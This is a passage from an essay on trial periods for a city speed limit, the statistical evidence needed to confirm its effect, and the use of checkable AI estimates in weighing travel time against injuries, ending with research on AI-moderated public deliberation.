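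The council could instead adopt the limit for two years and require a new vote to extend it. This protects people from a mistake only if someone can detect it in time. With 120 injuries a year on the affected streets, confirming a fall of 14% by the usual statistical standards would take about six years of records from before the change and six from after it. Ten such cities acting together could do it with less than a year on each side, before allowing for shared influences such as weather. A temporary rule in one city should therefore be part of a joint trial. Otherwise, the council will vote again with little more evidence than it had the first time. Some decisions can't be reversed, such as closing a railway line and selling the land, and for these the ministry should insist on a fuller explanation at the start.

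Citizens or their representatives have to decide how much inconvenience an avoided injury is worth, because no check can settle that. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed that voters choose the goals and betting markets estimate which policies would achieve them. An AI whose estimates others can check could take the markets' place. Suppose drivers make 20,000 journeys a day in the city and the new limit adds two minutes to each, or about 243,000 hours a year in total. That is about 8,100 hours per avoided injury if the limit prevents 30 injuries, as the AI first reported, and about 14,300 if it prevents 17. Residents who had voted to accept up to 10,000 hours per injury would get the limit under the first estimate but not under the second.

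Few people have a settled view on how many hours an injury is worth, and their answers may depend on the wording of the question. A single ratio also doesn't show that the people who lose time are mostly drivers, while many of the injured are pedestrians and cyclists. The vote should therefore follow a public discussion of who gains and who loses. Using AI to run that discussion could discourage people from taking part. In an experiment with 1,850 people in Germany, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a public deliberation when AI would carry out tasks such as moderating it, and expected the discussion to be worse.
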